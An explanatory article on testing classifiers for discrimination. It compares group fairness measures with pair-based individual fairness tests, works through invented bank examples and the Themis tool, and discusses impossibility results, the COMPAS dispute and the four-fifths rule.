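# Group and individual fairness tests for classifiers, and the discrimination they miss

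## What a fairness test checks

A fairness test checks whether a classifier treats people differently because of a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which the classifier should not discriminate. A classifier is a program that assigns each case to a category. For example, a bank's classifier approves or refuses loans, and a welfare office's classifier flags applications for investigation or lets them through. Some fairness tests compare rates between groups, such as the approval rates of men and women. Others compare the treatment of two similar people.

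Most such classifiers learn from records of past cases, so they can reproduce discrimination that nobody wrote into the program. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data or the code, but they can usually feed the classifier inputs and examine its outputs.

Suppose a bank uses a classifier to approve or refuse loan applications. Its inputs are the applicant's name, age, sex, race, postcode, income, savings, employment status and the amount requested. Age, sex and race are the protected attributes, and the rest are ordinary inputs. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) uses a similar example, a program called LOAN. The bank could delete age, sex and race from the inputs, but the remaining postcode can reveal a good deal about race.

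### The parts of a fairness test

*Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 100 papers, defines fairness testing as running software on a set of inputs to find mismatches between its required and actual fairness. This definition excludes manual code review and mathematical proofs of the software's properties. A tester has to settle the fairness condition, the test inputs, the test oracle and the test of adequacy.

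The fairness condition states what ought to hold. For the bank, it might be that the approval rates of men and women differ by no more than five percentage points. People have to choose this condition because no test can supply it. IBM's AIF360 toolkit alone offers more than 70 measures, and Chen and colleagues regard the choice among them as a negotiation between everyone with a stake in the system. *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* (Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues, 2026) argues that the common measures carry Western ideas of equity into places where people may not share them. Whether or not this is true, a test report should state who chose the condition and why.

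Test inputs are the cases on which the tester runs the classifier. A group test needs a set of people with varied demographics, which the bank's own records may provide. An individual test needs pairs of similar people. Records seldom contain two applicants who match in everything except race, so testers usually generate the pairs. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) points out that changing a protected attribute can produce a person who could not exist and so trigger a false alarm.

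The test oracle is the rule that decides whether an output counts as a failure. For a calculator the rule is easy, since the tester knows what two plus two should be. A loan decision has no known correct answer, and a single refusal cannot show discrimination. Testers can instead compare outputs with each other. For example, a tester who does not know the sine of 37 degrees can still check that a program returns the same value for 143 degrees, because the two sines are equal. Software engineers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. In the fairness version, changing only an applicant's sex should not change the decision. For group tests, the oracle is a statistic with a threshold, such as the five points above. Chen and colleagues consider a threshold of exactly zero too strict, and they admit that finding the right number is hard.

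If a tester runs 200 applications through a classifier and finds no violation, the classifier may satisfy the fairness condition, or the tester may have tried too few applications or the wrong ones. An adequacy criterion is a standard for telling these cases apart. According to *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024), such a criterion measures the quality of a set of tests, can signal when to stop testing, and guides the selection of further cases. In *Software Fairness* (2022), Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues reviewed 164 publications and found little or no work on adequacy. In 2026, Barcomb and colleagues were still calling for fairness testing to have its own adequacy criteria.

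A full process continues after the test result, with a report that lets engineers reproduce any failure, then a repair, and then monitoring once the classifier is in use. Actual practice may fall short of this. De Souza Santos and colleagues interviewed 22 professionals on AI projects, who mostly described ad hoc checks, though all 22 worked for one South American software company.

### Group fairness

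Group fairness requires that a chosen rate be about equal between groups. Its common versions differ in which people go into the rate. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the bank, with these invented results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay the loan | 600 | 500 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 480 (80%) | 400 (80%) |
| Would default | 400 | 500 |
| Approved among those who would default | 120 (30%) | 50 (10%) |
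| Approved overall | 600 (60%) | 450 (45%) |

Write P(approve | women) for the share of women whom the classifier approves, and add further conditions after a comma. The definitions are then:

- Statistical parity, also called demographic parity: P(approve | women) = P(approve | men). Here 45% stands against 60%, a group gap of 15 percentage points.
- Equal opportunity: P(approve | women, would repay) = P(approve | men, would repay). Here both rates are 80%, a gap of zero.
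- Equalized odds: the equal opportunity equation, plus P(approve | women, would default) = P(approve | men, would default). Here the second equation fails, with 10% against 30%, a gap of 20 points.

So one classifier, on one set of applicants, fails statistical parity, meets equal opportunity and fails equalized odds. (Whether a loan that the borrower cannot repay is a favour to the borrower is a fair question, and the formula is silent on it.)

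Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they found statistical parity inadequate. A perfect classifier would approve exactly the people who would repay. In the table, that is 60% of the men and 50% of the women, so the classifier would fail statistical parity with a gap of ten percentage points. It would pass equal opportunity and equalized odds because, in both groups, it approves everyone who would repay and no one who would not.

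Checking statistical parity requires only the decisions and the applicants' groups. Checking the two later definitions also requires knowing who would have repaid, which the bank never observes for the people it turns away.

Real rates almost never match exactly, so testers allow a tolerance. *TESTSGD* (Zhang and Wang, 2022) counts a classifier as fair to a group if the group's rate of favourable outcomes differs from everyone else's by no more than a fixed amount. When an attribute has more than two values, Galhotra and colleagues subtract the smallest rate from the largest. If the bank approves 52%, 47% and 41% of applicants in three age bands, the difference is 11 percentage points.

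### Individual fairness

Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar outcomes. The standard formulation comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. It uses two distances. One, d(x, y), measures how far apart persons x and y are for the task at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other, D, measures how far apart their outcomes are. A classifier M is fair if, for every pair of people,

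D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

In words, the distance between two people's outcomes may not exceed the distance between the people. M(x) is a set of probabilities because the definition allows the classifier to decide partly by chance. With two possible outcomes, the simplest choice for D is the difference between the two people's approval probabilities. If two applicants are 0.05 apart and the first has a 70% chance of approval, the second must have a chance between 65% and 75%.

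The definition includes an element of chance because a classifier that answers only yes or no can produce outcome distances of only 0 or 1. It would therefore have to give the same answer to any two people less than 1 apart. This makes the definition a better fit for a score or a probability than for a yes-or-no decision.

The result then depends on the distance d, which someone has to define. They must decide, for example, how much difference in income makes two borrowers dissimilar. Dwork and colleagues wanted the distance to be public and open to revision, and they imagined a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organization proposing it. They conceded that obtaining a justified distance was among the most challenging aspects of their approach.

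Software testers mostly avoid having to agree on a distance between individuals by using a narrower form of individual fairness. Galhotra and colleagues require the same output for any two individuals who are identical except in the protected attributes under test. In the bank's case, two applicants with the same name, postcode, income, savings, employment status and requested amount must get the same decision, whatever their age, sex or race. The test oracle checks whether the two outputs are equal.

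A pair test checks individual fairness by comparing the classifier's outputs for two inputs that differ only in protected attributes. If the outputs differ, the two inputs are a discriminatory pair. The usual term in the literature is "individual discriminatory instance", which *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing (2025)* uses. The causal discrimination score is the share of inputs whose output changes when only the protected attributes change. If a tester switches the sex on 1,000 applications and 30 decisions change, the score for sex is 3%.

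The narrow form covers much less than the original. It places no limit on how differently the bank treats two women whose incomes differ by a pound. It also keeps every ordinary input fixed, although a person of another race might well have lived at another address. Counterfactual fairness, a related but stricter test, also changes the inputs that depend on race, but it requires a causal model.

### Where the definitions came from

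Both ideas are older than machine learning. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in much of American education and employment, people began to ask whether entrance exams and hiring tests broke the law. As Hutchinson and Mitchell recount in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018), researchers worked out much of the mathematics now used in fairness tests within about a decade. In 1966 the psychologist Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination in hiring as unequal chances of getting a job for people equally likely to succeed at it. Nancy Cole proposed what is now called equal opportunity in 1973, and Petersen and Novick considered the equivalent of equalized odds in 1976. Thorndike had already warned that a definition based on individuals' predicted scores and one based on groups "will always be in conflict". By the end of the 1970s, researchers had largely stopped this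 work without agreeing on how to decide whether a test was fair.

Hutchinson and Mitchell date the revival in machine learning from 2011, when Dwork and colleagues published their paper. Automated fairness testing followed in 2017 with Themis, which Galhotra and colleagues believed was the first tool to generate its own test inputs for causal discrimination. Chen and colleagues found that 89% of the fairness testing papers they collected had appeared since 2019.

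### Subtle discrimination

A single-attribute test is a group test that divides people by one protected attribute at a time, such as sex and then race. According to Soremekun and colleagues, most methods work on single attributes. Subtle discrimination is discrimination that the usual single-attribute or pair tests do not show. Zhang and Wang introduced the term for discrimination against groups defined by several protected attributes together, but tests can also miss discrimination that works through a proxy, cancels out in an average, or depends on conditions met only in use.

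Testing each protected attribute separately can miss gaps between groups defined by a combination of attributes. Suppose the bank receives equal numbers of applications from white men, white women, Hispanic men and Hispanic women, and approves 40%, 60%, 60% and 40% of them. Men and women both have an approval rate of 50%, and so do white and Hispanic applicants. Separate tests for sex and race would find no gap, even though the approval rate for Hispanic women is 20 points lower than for Hispanic men. People defined by two or more protected attributes form an intersectional subgroup; *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization (2026)* gives the example of white women older than 60. One remedy is to test every subgroup, but their number grows quickly, as *humancompatible.detect (2025)* notes. Two sexes, five racial groups and ten age bands make 100 subgroups, so 2,000 applicants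 would give an average of only 20 people in each.

A proxy is an ordinary input that carries information about a protected attribute. An applicant's postcode is a proxy for race where people of different races live in different districts. A pair test that changes only the applicant's race does not change the postcode, so a classifier that marks down certain districts gives the same result both times and passes. A group test by race could still reveal the gap between races if the bank knows its applicants' race. Deleting race from the inputs does not help, because other features can predict it, as Hardt and colleagues observe. In 2016, Amazon's software for choosing free same-day delivery areas excluded minority neighbourhoods even though race was not an input.

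A group test can also miss discrimination when differences within subgroups cancel out. Suppose half the men and half the women who apply for loans are salaried and the rest are self-employed. The classifier approves 70% of salaried men and 50% of salaried women, but 30% of self-employed men and 50% of self-employed women. Each sex has a 50% approval rate overall, so the group gap is zero, although sex may be affecting decisions in both subgroups. Galhotra and colleagues give this kind of cancellation as a reason for testing pairs. They also describe a program that gives loans to a random 30% of one race and to the 30% of another race with the most savings. The approval rates are equal, although the two groups face different procedures.

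Some discrimination appears only after a classifier is deployed, because it depends on who applies and under what circumstances. If a bank's classifier considers only income and savings, it will show no gap by age in a town where young and old are equally well off. If the bank then expands into a region where older people hold most of the savings, a gap will open even though the classifier hasn't changed. Discrimination can also depend on how the input was captured. *CIFA (2026)*, a work on face analysis, describes how lighting, image quality and pose interact with demographic attributes to produce failures in subgroups that an ordinary breakdown by race or sex would not isolate. A bank that checks identity photographs by machine could see such failures in pictures taken on cheap phones in poor light, but a test on studio portraits would miss them.

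## Choosing between group tests and individual tests

A group test and a pair test can give opposite results for the same classifier. This section uses a few invented banks as examples to show how this happens, then uses algebra to show how far apart the two results can be.

### Banks that pass the group test

Galhotra and colleagues imagined a bank that lends to a random 30% of the purple race and to the 30% of the green race with the most savings. The group gap is zero because the bank lends to the same share of each race.

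A pair test on this bank gives a very different result. Suppose that savings are distributed the same way in both races, and that each application has a fixed lottery number, so the same application always gets the same decision. Among applicants with savings in the top 30%, all get the loan if green but only 30% do if purple, so switching race changes the decision for 70% of them. Among the rest, none get the loan if green and 30% do if purple, so switching race changes the decision for 30%. The causal discrimination score is therefore 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 30% = 42%.

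The slides that Galhotra and colleagues made for the paper contain a more extreme example. In Europe, the bank lends to every green applicant and to no purple one, and in Asia it does the opposite. If equal numbers of each race apply on each continent, both races have an approval rate of 50% and the group gap is again zero. Yet changing an applicant's race always changes the decision, so the causal discrimination score is 100%. A group test run separately for each continent would also expose this bank, but the tester would have to think of splitting the applicants by continent, which the pair test doesn't require.

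### A bank that passes the pair test

Now suppose the bank looks only at the applicant's district. It approves everyone who lives in the north of the city and refuses everyone else. The north is home to 80% of the green applicants and 30% of the purple ones. Changing the race on an application never changes the decision, so the causal discrimination score is zero. The group gap in approval rates is 50 percentage points.

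Amazon's choice of areas for same-day delivery worked much like this, and it would have passed a pair test on race. The company reversed its decision within days, after protests from politicians and residents in Boston, New York and Chicago. The slides by Galhotra and colleagues list the case under fair software that may appear to discriminate, though people in the excluded neighbourhoods would probably have disagreed with that description.

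### The two Themis scores

Themis, the tool that Galhotra and colleagues built, measures both kinds of discrimination. An application is a pair (g, z), where g is the value of the protected attribute and z is all the other inputs. Let S(g, z) be 1 if the classifier approves the application and 0 if it refuses.

- **Group discrimination score.** Let p(g) be the share of applications with value g that the classifier approves. The score is the largest p(g) minus the smallest.
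- **Causal discrimination score.** This is the share of applications (g, z) for which some other value g′ exists such that S(g′, z) ≠ S(g, z).

Both scores also work for several protected attributes at once, with g standing for a combination such as "purple and over 40". Adding attributes never lowers either score, and Themis uses this to skip many tests.

The user gives Themis the program, a description of valid inputs, a confidence level and an acceptable margin of error. To compute the group score, Themis takes each value of g in turn, fills in the other inputs at random and counts approvals. To compute the causal score, it generates a complete application at random and tries the other values of g until the output changes or no values remain. It stores every output to avoid running the same application twice.

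Themis stops sampling once it has taken a minimum number of samples and z\*√(p(1 − p)/r) is below the chosen margin of error. Here p is the share measured so far, r is the number of samples, and z\* is a constant set by the confidence level, about 2.58 for 99%. At 99% confidence with a margin of five percentage points, a share near 50% needs about 664 samples and a share near 10% needs about 239.

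### Why the group score cannot exceed the causal score

The two scores obey a simple inequality, provided that the other inputs have the same distribution in every group. Take the groups with the highest and lowest approval rates and call them a and b. Every z then falls into one of three classes:

- The classifier gives both groups the same answer.
- It approves a and refuses b. Let u be the share of applications with such a z.
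- It approves b and refuses a. Let v be their share.

The cases with the same answer add equally to both approval rates, because each z is as common in a as in b. They drop out of the difference, which leaves

p(a) − p(b) = u − v.

With only two groups, an application counts towards the causal score exactly when its z is counted in u or v, so the causal score is u + v. Since v cannot be negative, u − v ≤ u + v, so the group score cannot exceed the causal score. With more groups, other comparisons can only add to the causal score, so the inequality still holds.

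This also explains why the banks passed the group test. The lottery bank has u = v = 21%, which gives a group score of 0 and a causal score of 42%. The bank with two continents has u = v = 50%. The group and causal scores are equal only when every change of decision favours the same group.

The inequality does not hold for the district bank because its condition is not met. A northern address is more common among green applicants (80%) than among purple ones (30%), so the cases with the same answer no longer cancel out. Here u and v are both zero, and the whole 50-point gap comes from where applicants live.

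Galhotra and colleagues prove their theorem for the set of all possible inputs, each counted once. The condition then holds automatically, since every district appears as often with a green applicant as with a purple one. Even the group score for the district bank would therefore be zero on inputs that Themis generates itself. To find the 50 points, the tester has to supply real applicants, or a description of how real applicants differ. Themis accepts these and reports the result as "apparent discrimination". It attaches no confidence level, because the tester has to judge how well the sample represents the people who will apply.

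### What Themis found in 2017

Galhotra and colleagues tried Themis on 20 classifiers. Some predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and others predicted from German bank records whether a person had good credit. Eight came from standard machine learning methods with no protection against discrimination. The other 12 came from four methods that researchers had designed to reduce it, for example by adjusting the training data or by penalizing a link between the output and gender. These are some of the results on the census data:

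| Classifier | Race, group | Race, causal | Gender, group | Gender, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree designed to be fair on gender | 36.55% | 38.40% | 0.52% | 11.27% |
| Ordinary decision tree | 0.11% | 0.05% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Naive Bayes designed to be fair on race | 0.08% | 0.08% | 35.20% | 34.50% |
| Logistic regression designed to be fair on race | 2.10% | 1.13% | 8.90% | 7.20% |
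| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.02% | 2.80% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The decision tree in the top row would have passed almost any group test on gender, yet changing only the gender changed the prediction for 11.27% of the inputs. The two scores imply that about 5.9% of the inputs got a better prediction as one gender (u) and about 5.4% as the other (v).

The same tree had a causal score of 38.40% on race, which it was not trained to protect. Galhotra and colleagues conclude that training the tree to be fair on gender made it discriminate by race. The ordinary tree's very low scores support this conclusion, as does the naive Bayes classifier, which was almost perfectly fair on race but had a causal score of 34.50% on gender. However, these are small models from 2017, and comparing single trained classifiers cannot show how often such side effects occur. The result is best taken as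 a reason to test the attributes that nobody tried to protect.

The theorem concerns the true scores, but Themis only estimates them from random samples, so its results can seem to contradict the theorem, as several do. In the fourth row, the group scores are higher than the causal ones by 0.97 points on race and 1.70 points on gender. Another experiment in the paper had a margin of error of five points at 99% confidence. With that margin, each approval rate would have a standard error of about 1.9 points and the difference between two rates would have one of about 2.7, so a reversal of 1.7 points would be unremarkable.

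The group score tends to overstate the difference between groups because it is the largest rate minus the smallest, so it can never be negative. Even if the true rates are equal, the estimated rates will differ by chance, and the score will be above zero.

A tester cannot rely on the two scores agreeing, even though they were close in most of the 20 classifiers and *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* notes earlier findings that individual and group fairness can be correlated. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of fairness in recommender systems, which suggest items such as films to users. Across eight runs on three datasets, it found that recommendations could be highly fair to groups and very unfair to individuals.

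### Whether the two ideals conflict

So far the disagreement has been about measurements. Philosophers and computer scientists also dispute whether group and individual fairness are rival ideals.

Dwork and colleagues argued that statistical parity alone is too weak, because a classifier can satisfy it regardless of which members of a group receive the good outcome. A bank hostile to a minority could approve enough minority applicants to satisfy parity but choose those least likely to repay, then cite their defaults as grounds for refusing the rest. Unfair selection can also result from ignorance. Suppose the most talented members of one culture study engineering while those of another study finance. An employer who looks only for finance graduates could hire equal shares of both cultures and still pass over the best people in the first.

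Dwork and colleagues also recognized that individual fairness does not guarantee parity. The Earthmover distance between two groups is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that members of one group would have to move for their distribution to match the other group's. For a metric d with values up to 1, they prove that this equals the largest gap in approval rates that an individually fair classifier can produce.

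Suppose the district bank's regulator sets d at 1 for two people from different districts and at 0 for two people from the same one. Half of the green applicants would have to move out of the north to match the purple ones, so the Earthmover distance is 0.5, and a gap of 50 points is compatible with individual fairness. If the regulator instead decides that districts are irrelevant and sets d at 0 throughout, the permitted gap is zero and the bank fails. The original definition can therefore detect the district bank's discrimination, depending on the distance, but a pair test can't because it holds the district fixed.

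Dwork and colleagues give an example in which such a permitted gap does harm. A minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members belong to a cluster of people with low credit scores, along with an equal number of people from the majority. Individual fairness allows a lender to show this cluster a different loan advertisement, since its members' credit differs from everyone else's. If the lender makes that advertisement deliberately off-putting, it drives away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority, without treating any two similar people differently. For cases like this, Dwork and colleagues suggest requiring parity between the groups, keeping individual fairness within each group and relaxing it between them.

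A sacrifice like this is often unavoidable. Suppose the district bank approves northerners with probability m and everyone else with probability n, whatever their race. The green approval rate is then 0.8m + 0.2n and the purple rate is 0.3m + 0.7n, so the gap is 0.5(m − n). The gap closes only if m = n, when everyone has the same chance of approval. To close it any other way, the bank must treat neighbours of different races differently.

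Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, argue in general terms that if a model's scores differ between groups, an adjustment that removes the difference with as little change as possible must depend on group membership. Two people in different groups with identical features and scores then receive different outcomes. According to *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024), randomizing around the best adjusted predictions does not remove this conflict, at least under the assumptions of its theorem.

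Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the conflict between the two kinds of fairness is only apparent. He imagines a bank whose records show that men repaid their loans more often than women. The bank might find that clerks had been more lenient with men about late payments, and that more women were single parents with unpredictable expenses. If the bank regards these causes as unjust, it can adopt either statistical parity or individual fairness with a distance measure adjusted to count a woman with some late payments as similar to a man with fewer.

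If the bank instead concludes that the difference reflects personal choices, it could compare men and women on their unadjusted records. Or it could use a group measure called equal calibration, which requires a predicted chance of repayment to be equally accurate for both sexes but allows their approval rates to differ. Either view of the causes leads to one individual measure and one group measure. Binns thinks the real disagreement is about why the records differ. He also points out that individual fairness is less individual than it sounds, because it still judges people by generalizing from others with the same features.

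Both sides can be right, because the impossibility results assume a fixed distance between individuals and Binns lets it change. Adjusting that distance to bring the groups closer together lowers the Earthmover distance between them, and with it the largest permitted gap. Dwork and colleagues had already suggested this adjustment. Someone must still decide how much adjustment is just, and Binns concedes that agreeing on this is hard.

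If the bank deliberately gives less weight to late payments by women, switching the sex on an application will sometimes change the decision, and a pair test will report the pair as discriminatory. Fleisher (2021) similarly objects in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* that methods requiring identical results when only a protected attribute changes cannot count any corrective measure as fair. Before calling such pairs failures, a tester should ask whether the bank intended the adjustment and whether the law permits it.

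Fleisher's main target is the idea that individual fairness *defines* fairness. He gives four arguments:

- **Similar treatment is not enough.** A university that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, but capable applicants can still complain of unfairness.
- **Judges of similarity may be biased.** Some researchers derive the distance from people's judgments. If those people share a prejudice, asking more of them will not average it out.
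- **The distance presupposes moral judgments.** One university favours white applicants because racism makes them likelier to succeed there. Another adds points to Black applicants' test scores to offset unequal access to preparation. Each can construct a distance by which it treats similar people similarly, so the definition cannot tell the two apart.
- **Some values have no common scale.** A committee cannot choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then gains 20 points on a test, and the committee still cannot choose. If indecision means equal distance from an ideal applicant, then Bridget is as far from the ideal as Claire was before the test and as Claire is after it. But Claire has improved, so her two distances must differ, which is a contradiction.

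Not all of the arguments against individual fairness apply to testing. A bank that refuses everyone satisfies individual fairness, but it also has a group gap of zero, so the first argument is no reason to prefer group tests. The arguments about biased judges and incommensurable values concern the distance between individuals, which a pair test does not use. A pair test still requires moral judgment, since someone has to decide which attributes to protect and which inputs to hold fixed. Fleisher accepts that violations of individual fairness are evidence of unfairness and recommends using both kinds of measure together. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) also treats them as complementary.

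### What researchers test

Research on fairness testing uses individual fairness much more than group fairness. Du and Chen (2024), in *Contexts Matter*, searched five years of publications and selected 53 papers on the fairness testing of deep learning systems. Individual fairness was at least three times as common as group fairness in these papers, and nearly all those that proposed a new way to generate tests used individual fairness.

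The balance is different in software fairness as a whole, which includes methods for reducing discrimination. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 56 papers on group fairness and 36 on individual fairness among 95. The testing literature probably differs because a program can generate pairs and compare their outputs without knowing who would have repaid a loan. A tester who picks up a tool from that literature will probably get a pair test, which won't detect banks that decide by district.

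### When to use which test

A tester should run a group test on people who resemble the actual applicants. The test detects a gap between racial groups whatever the cause, but it doesn't show whether that cause is race itself, a proxy for race or a real difference in ability to repay.

A pair test suits a tester who has access to the classifier but no records of applicants, and its evidence is easy to show to others. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any failure of individual fairness should yield finite evidence. A discriminatory pair provides such evidence with two applications, whereas a gap between groups in a sample could always be due to chance.

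However, a few pairs reveal little about the scale of a problem. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) observes that tools of this kind typically report that discriminatory cases exist, without testing whether differences between groups are statistically significant. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) adds that isolated pairs may not reveal a pattern affecting a whole subgroup.

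When the protected attribute is among the classifier's inputs, the tester should run both tests and read the results together:

| | Low causal score | High causal score |
|---|---|---|
| **Small group gap** | Neither test shows discrimination on this attribute. Test combinations of attributes next. | The attribute changes decisions, but the effects largely cancel out. Find the input that decides whom they favour, such as the continent. |
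| **Large group gap** | Other inputs produce the gap. Check whether they are proxies or have a sound connection with repayment. | The attribute changes decisions, and other inputs may add to the gap. Examine the discriminatory pairs, then see how much of the gap a repair removes. |

If the classifier does not receive the protected attribute, the causal score for that attribute is always zero, so the tester should start with a group test on real applicants.

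## Running a group test

A group test requires only one subtraction or division. Before doing it, the tester has to choose which rate and which groups to compare, whether to use a difference or a ratio, and how large a gap counts as a failure.

### Choosing the rate

Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the bank, and that the tester somehow knows who would repay. In each group 600 people would. The classifier decides as follows:

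| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 480 | 390 |
| Would repay, refused | 120 | 210 |
| Would default, approved | 20 | 110 |
| Would default, refused | 380 | 290 |

These counts give several rates, and each has its own gap:

| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved overall | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Approved among those who would repay | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Approved among those who would default | 5% | 27.5% | 22.5 points |
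| Would repay among those approved | 96% | 78% | 18 points |

The classifier satisfies statistical parity exactly but fails equal opportunity by 15 percentage points. It refuses 35% of the women who would repay, compared with 20% of the men who would. Overall approval rates are still equal because it also approves 110 women who would default. This could happen if the classifier had been trained mostly on men's records and so predicted women's repayment less accurately.

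The bank could cite the first row to call the classifier fair. A creditworthy woman refused a loan could cite the second as evidence of discrimination against women. Someone arguing that the classifier discriminates against men could cite the third, since men who would default are much less likely to get a loan than women who would. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter, says that no single criterion is both necessary and sufficient for fairness, and warns against picking a test for convenience.

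A sensible way to choose which rate to compare is to ask whom a wrong decision hurts. In lending, it most obviously hurts people who were refused but would have repaid, which suggests testing for equal opportunity. When a welfare office flags claims for investigation, it hurts honest claimants, so the tester should compare the share of honest claimants flagged in each group. Statistical parity is useful when the true outcomes are unknown or the records of them are suspect. The tester should write down the choice before seeing the results, because with four rates available it is easy to find one that makes the classifier look fair.

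### Why the rates cannot all match

When the groups' base rates (the shares that would repay) differ, it is usually impossible to avoid the choice by making every rate match. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved this for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), and Chouldechova proved a version for yes-or-no decisions in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). In the example, the base rates are equal, at 60%, so a better classifier could close all four gaps.

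Chouldechova's version takes only a line of algebra. For one group, let

- b be the base rate,
- t be the share approved among those who would repay,
- f be the share approved among those who would default, and
- v be the share who would repay among those approved.

Of the whole group, a share bt is approved and would repay, and a share (1 − b)f is approved and would default. So v = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f), which rearranges to

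f = t × b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v.

If two groups have the same t and the same v but different base rates, they must have different values of f. The only exceptions are classifiers that approve nobody who would repay (t = 0) or nobody who would default (v = 1).

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 men would repay but only 500 of 1,000 women, and that the bank approves 80% of the people who would repay in each group. It can then equalize the repayment rate among approved applicants or the approval rate among defaulters:

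| | Men | Women, first option | Women, second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved among those who would repay | 480 of 600 (80%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Approved among those who would default | 120 of 400 (30%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| Would repay among those approved | 480 of 600 (80%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 400 of 550 (73%) |

Under the first option, approved men and women default at the same rate, but the error rates differ by sex. Under the second, the error rates match, but approved women default more often than approved men. Approval rates differ by sex under both options.

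Kleinberg and colleagues considered classifiers that give each applicant a score between 0 and 1. Such a score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay, in each group. The average score in a group must then equal its base rate b. Let x be the average score of those who would repay and y the average score of those who would default. Then bx + (1 − b)y = b, so

y = (1 − x) × b/(1 − b).

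If x is 0.8 in both groups, y is 0.3 for the men and 0.2 for the women. The two groups can have the same x and the same y only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means perfect prediction.

The choice of which rate to compare can largely determine the verdict, as it did in a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 45% of Black defendants higher-risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants with similar scores reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both claims could be true because the recorded rate of reoffending was higher among the Black defendants.

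The theorem does not justify every gap, though. If 52% of men and 50% of women would repay, and x is again 0.8, the values of y differ by only 1.7 points, well within a five-point tolerance. A tester who is told that a large gap is mathematically unavoidable should ask for the base rates and calculate the gap they produce. The records behind those base rates may also be wrong.

### Choosing the groups

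With two groups there is only one comparison to make. Suppose instead that the bank has 800 green applicants and approves 50% of them, 100 purple applicants and approves 70%, and 100 orange applicants and approves 42%. The gap for orange applicants depends on the comparison:

| Orange applicants (42%) against | Rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The group with the highest rate (purple) | 70% | 28 points |
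| The largest group (green) | 50% | 8 points |
| Everyone else together | 52.2% | 10.2 points |

With a limit of ten points, the bank passes only if the tester uses the majority as the reference. Comparing the highest rate with the lowest, as Themis does, finds the worst pair and needs no reference group, but chance inflates this gap, especially when there are many small groups. Comparing one group with everyone else is steadier, but for small groups this is mostly a comparison with the majority, and it understates the gap if "everyone else" includes another badly treated group. Using the majority as the reference works only if the majority is the best-treated group, which it isn't here.

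The tester must also decide who counts as an applicant. If the bank's website discourages orange people more than others from finishing the form, approval rates among completed applications won't show this.

### Difference or ratio

Suppose the bank offers a very selective loan and approves 2% of the men who apply and 1% of the women. The difference is one percentage point, which is within almost any tolerance. The ratio is 0.5, so a woman has half a man's chance of approval. The difference measures how many people the gap affects, about 10 in every 1,000 women, and the ratio measures how unequal the chances are. When an outcome is rare, the difference can be small even when the chances are very unequal, so the tester should always look at the ratio too.

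The ratio has its own weakness, because it changes when the tester counts refusals instead of approvals. The same bank refuses 98% of men and 99% of women, a ratio of 0.99. The difference is one percentage point either way. When approval rates are high, the approval ratio can be close to 1 even though one group is refused much more often. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification (Questions and Answers)* gives an example in which rejecting people with an arrest record would disqualify 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected.

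The simplest remedy is to report both rates, their difference and their ratio, and to state which outcome the ratio is based on. This should normally be the rarer outcome, because the ratio is most informative there.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold is a ratio of 0.8, which comes from US employment law. California's Fair Employment Practice Commission published an 80% test in 1972, on the advice of a technical committee, and federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

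In the EEOC's four-step test, the employer calculates each group's selection rate, finds the highest, divides every other rate by it, and checks whether any result is below 80%. If an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants, the ratios to the white rate are 85%, 80% and 75%. Only the last indicates "adverse impact", meaning a substantially different selection rate that disadvantages a group.

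The four-fifths rule allows a gap of up to a fifth of the highest rate, which is two percentage points when the highest rate is 10% and 18 points when it is 90%. A five-point limit is therefore stricter than the four-fifths rule when the highest rate is above 25%, and looser when it is below.

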